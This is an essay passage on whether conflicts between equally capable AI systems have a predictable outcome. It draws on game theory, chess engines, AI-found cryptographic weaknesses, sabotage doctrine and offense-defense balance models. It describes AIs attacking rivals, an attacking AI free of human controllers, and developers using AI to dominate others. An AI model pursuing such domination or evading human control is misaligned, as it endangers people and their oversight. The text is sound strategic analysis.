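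The follower has almost caught up on short tasks, but the gap on long ones has grown from 69 steps to 693. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, the gap eventually closes even if the leader's computing power grows at a faster exponential rate. The gap may never close on measures without a maximum. A twofold difference in mistakes is also substantial, because under one widely used scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power in training.

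When rivals compete directly, a tiny lead may be enough to win. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. If luck affects the result, the leader is only more likely to win. Tests against people can also fail to show a difference in skill between programs. A chess program on a cheap phone and the strongest program in the world would both beat any human from a normal start, but the strongest program would beat the one on the phone.

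Stockfish gives a rough idea of how much a lead of a few months might matter. Three years of progress improved its play as much as 16 times the thinking time would have. If that progress was steady, six months of it was equivalent to only about 1.6 times the thinking time, and a rival six months behind could have made up the difference with modestly more computing power. General AI systems may improve much faster than chess programs, so a six-month lead could matter far more for them.

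The comparison also leaves out new capabilities. Both sides in chess always have the same kinds of pieces, whereas an AI developer that is three months ahead might discover a way to attack computer networks that its rival doesn't know about. More computing power wouldn't help the rival until it found a defence. As in Seven's example, the developer would have to attack before then, and the rival might already be working on a defence.

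## Whether a real conflict has fixed rules and a known set of moves

Board games have a value because both players know every possible move, both follow the same rules, the game ends, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Most board games also give the players similar starting positions. Real conflicts can lack all of these features. Such a conflict sometimes has a value that nobody can work out, and sometimes has no value at all.

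### Moves that nobody has found yet

A move can exist before anyone knows about it. The first player could force a win in Connect Four long before Allen and Allis proved it in 1988. Similarly, mathematics and the laws of physics determine what two AIs could do to each other, whether or not either has thought of it. A conflict with undiscovered moves therefore still has a value, but that value is very hard to know.

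Two discoveries in late 2026 show that people can be wrong about which moves exist. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported attacks on two other algorithms, but those didn't affect any system in use. A year earlier, someone predicting the result of a cyberwar between two AIs would probably have assumed the cryptography was safe and left out this kind of attack.

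The two companies are close rivals, and both made their discoveries "in recent months". If AIs of similar ability usually find new moves at about the same time, no AI will be the only one to know a move for long. This is only one case, though, and outsiders can't tell how far ahead one company was, because the companies are withholding the exact dates and haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. Even a short lead might be enough to win a conflict, because systems stay exposed until their owners replace the cryptography.

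The other discovery showed that a move many people hoped for doesn't exist. Running an AI model mostly means multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations. Researchers had found faster methods, and many expected that the best possible exponent was 2. In November, OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The month before, OpenAI had published a method that reaches this exponent, which Shpilka (2026) has since written up in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

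The proof also gives a minimum for every size of matrix. When n is 10,000, the obvious method needs a trillion multiplications, and no method that works for all matrices can use fewer than 500 million. This limit applies even to a superintelligence. If two rival AIs both had methods close to the limit, neither could get ahead by inventing a better one, though they could still gain in other ways, such as by building faster chips. Maier notes that some problems people now solve by multiplying matrices may have better solutions that don't require multiplying them.

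Undiscovered moves would leave a conflict without a value only if there were always a better move to find. Suppose Alice and Bob each secretly write down a whole number, and the higher number wins. No number is best, because a higher one always exists. Randomising doesn't help, because whatever method Alice uses, Bob can write down a number high enough to beat hers 99% of the time. Alice can do the same to any method of Bob's. Neither can guarantee even a small chance of winning, so the game has no value. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover this game because its list of moves is infinite. Two AIs with limited time, matter and energy would have an enormous but probably finite number of possible actions.

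### Rules that players can break

An AI in a real conflict can break a treaty, though it is still bound by physical laws such as conservation of energy. Game theorists can model such violations by counting each one as another move, with its punishment as one of the consequences. This larger game still has a value, but it may be very different from the value of the game the players agreed to play.

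Suppose developer A needs three more months to finish a system that would let it dominate its rivals, and developer B needs five. If neither can interfere, A wins. Now suppose either side can spend a month on sabotage that sets the other back by two months. If B does this every month, A gains one month of progress and loses two, so it never finishes. A can do the same to B. Adding sabotage as a move changes the game's value from a win for A to a deadlock.

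In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the real race between AI superpowers already resembles this. They consider it relatively easy to sabotage a rival's AI project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres, so they expect states to stop any rival that tries to use AI to dominate the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works only if each side notices in time what the other is doing. If B in the example learned about A's project when A had a month left, B's sabotage would come too late.

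Rules also matter when only one side keeps them. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers a world with many superintelligent AIs, where those protecting people answer to companies, police forces, armies or governments. These organisations might not let their AIs expand into space, perhaps because it was outside their mandate. An attacking AI without human controllers would have no such restriction. Two equally capable AIs could then have different moves available, which is one way Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption can fail.

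### When a conflict ends, and what counts as winning

A rivalry between two AIs might never end. An endless game can still have a value if its rules include a way to score it. In nine men's morris, for example, a game that goes on forever because neither player can force a win counts as a draw. There is no agreed way to score an endless rivalry. If one AI controlled more resources for the first fifty years and the other for the next thousand, the winner would depend on when someone measured. The conflict can have a value only after somebody decides what to measure and when, and a different choice could give a different winner.

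A conflict could also reach something like an end. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses lock-in, the point after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. For instance, two countries could sign a treaty and have AIs enforce it. The countries would store copies of the original AI in several places and use them to check that later versions still had the same goal. If this worked, the treaty's division of power would be like the final score of a game.

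Shared interests cause a deeper problem, because perfect play can then lead to more than one outcome. In Goldstein's example of a war that both sides can limit, each side does best by matching the other's choice of restraint or total war. Two perfect players could therefore end up in a limited war or a total one, and neither would gain by changing strategy alone.

Each side can guarantee itself only 0.1, its payoff in a total war, but gets 0.4 if both hold back. In a zero-sum game, perfect players would get exactly what they can guarantee themselves. So this conflict has no single value, even for someone who knows every move and every payoff. The result depends partly on what the two sides expect of each other. A conflict between AIs would come closer to having a single value if they wanted the same resources for incompatible purposes and fighting destroyed very little.

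### How the balance between attack and defence changes with investment

A game can have a value even if it favours one side, as Hex and Kuhn poker do. But in a war that happens once, equally strong AIs can't take turns in the better role, and one may have to attack while the other defends. The result then depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend.

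In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens to this balance when both sides invest more. They find that attackers often benefit at first and defenders benefit later. One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and both sides search at random with equal effort:

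| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's flaws that the defender has also found | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few of the flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so extra searching gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker can find few that the defender hasn't.

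The same thing happens in their model of an invasion. Suppose the attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border, and each point has room for 100 of its units. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes. If each side has 100 units, the attacker sends all of its units to one point, meets 10 defenders and gets 80 units through. If each side has 300, the attacker fills three points, meets 30 defenders at each and gets 120 through. If each side has 500, the attacker meets 50 defenders at every point it strikes and gets nothing through.

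France's Maginot Line had a gap of this kind. Before the Second World War, the French fortified part of their eastern border but didn't extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

Defenders catch up in these models because they can eventually cover every point of attack, and full coverage stops the attacker. Each condition fails in some conflicts. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through if ten are fired, and 200 get through if 1,000 are fired. To do better, the ship would have to surround itself with a wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore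 expect larger numbers of missiles to keep favouring the attacker. They think drones might eventually favour the defender, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn.

The cryptographic weaknesses are a different kind of exception. In the software model, a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, but Anthropic and OpenAI already know about these weaknesses and don't expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards until the first half of 2027.

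The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they used similar automated tools. This could matter a great deal for equal AIs, because two copies of one AI that searched in the same way might find the same 50 flaws. The attacker would then have none to use, instead of 25. To find others, it would have to look where the defender wouldn't, which is difficult when both think alike.

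### Whether the balance really changes

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's people killed in war each year, which rises and falls a lot but shows no long-run trend. One possible reason is that attackers also have to defend themselves. A state that invents a powerful weapon should expect its rivals to copy it, so it will look for a defense too.

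*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that war deaths don't measure the balance. Easy conquest may cause more wars, but a strong defence can make wars longer, as it did in the First World War, so deaths could rise either way. Territory might be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups controlled 100,000 years ago.

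The reply's most important point is that attackers can destroy a society during a brief period when attacking is easy, and that society gains nothing when the balance recovers. Another point in the reply is that the worst wars have become deadlier. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several wars a century have done so since. A commenter suggested that this is simply because wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population, by the commenter's figure, but hardly affected the world total.

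The balance between attack and defense has changed in encryption. In the Second World War, experts could read many of the enemy's coded messages. By the early 2020s, anyone could download free software that, as far as the public knew, no government could break. People then put far more of their money and private business online because they could protect it. Losses from cyberattacks can therefore stay steady as a share of the economy even while the balance shifts greatly.

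Tabarrok's critic also argues that an AI fighting people might not have to defend against its own weapons. For instance, it could make the air unbreathable with little harm to itself. This argument is weaker for two AIs, which would probably have similar weaknesses. Each would have to expect the other to copy its weapons, so Tabarrok's reason for stability applies better to them than to an AI fighting people. But building a defence takes time, and AIs that invented new weapons every few weeks might fight before either had built one.

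Most recent assessments of a world with many capable AIs predict that attackers will gain in the near future. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and a "limited window" to strengthen their defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Their warning fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, when attackers are still finding flaws that defenders have missed, but it is a forecast by companies that sell AI and doesn't measure the balance between attack and defence. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect attackers to have the advantage, at least against AI projects, but they think this could prevent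 anyone from dominating.

A larger advantage for attack doesn't always make both sides worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to keep the peace, and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller, quicker and less damaging, although in a war between AIs even a quick defeat could be permanent.

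### When there is nothing left to invent

The comparison with board games would be strongest at technological maturity, which Forethought describes as the point where society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. Two AIs would then know the same fixed set of moves, so neither could lose to a new invention. They would also have had time to study those moves, so despite the huge number of possible actions, they might play much closer to perfectly than any AI could while new technologies kept appearing.

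Two mature AIs still might not know how a conflict between them would end under perfect play. Chess players have known every legal move for centuries, but nobody has proved whether White can force a win. The AIs could also hide their forces from each other, and they would have to decide whether fighting was worth the losses. Physics would determine whether a war favoured the attacker or the defender, or ruined both.

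Long distances might favour the defender. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. An attacker there would see our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to get here. The beam could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but would probably miss anything that had changed course at random in the meantime. An invading fleet would have to bring its own supplies and slow down in full view of the defenders.

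Forethought suggests that the balance of power could last forever if defenders had a large enough advantage everywhere. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* connects this possibility with space settlement. Each side could keep the star systems it reached first, even against a somewhat stronger rival. The race to settle them would then matter more than any later war, and a small head start could help more than a small lead in skill.

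Attackers might have the advantage over shorter distances. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects already help attackers in space. Goodman is writing about today's militaries, so mature technology could change the result. But a nearby attacker has fresher information about its targets and gives them less warning. If a first strike could destroy everything the other side had, two equal AIs would be like Fearon's gunslingers, and whichever was ready a moment earlier might win.

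Some weapons could destroy both sides. One hypothetical example is vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it. If two AIs could both trigger it and both wanted to survive, fear might keep the peace between them, as it has between nuclear powers. Peace among many would be much harder to keep. If a million independent civilisations each had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering vacuum decay in a given century, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that once many independent groups have spread through the galaxy, a catastrophe on this scale is almost inevitable without an extremely widespread and effective system of government.
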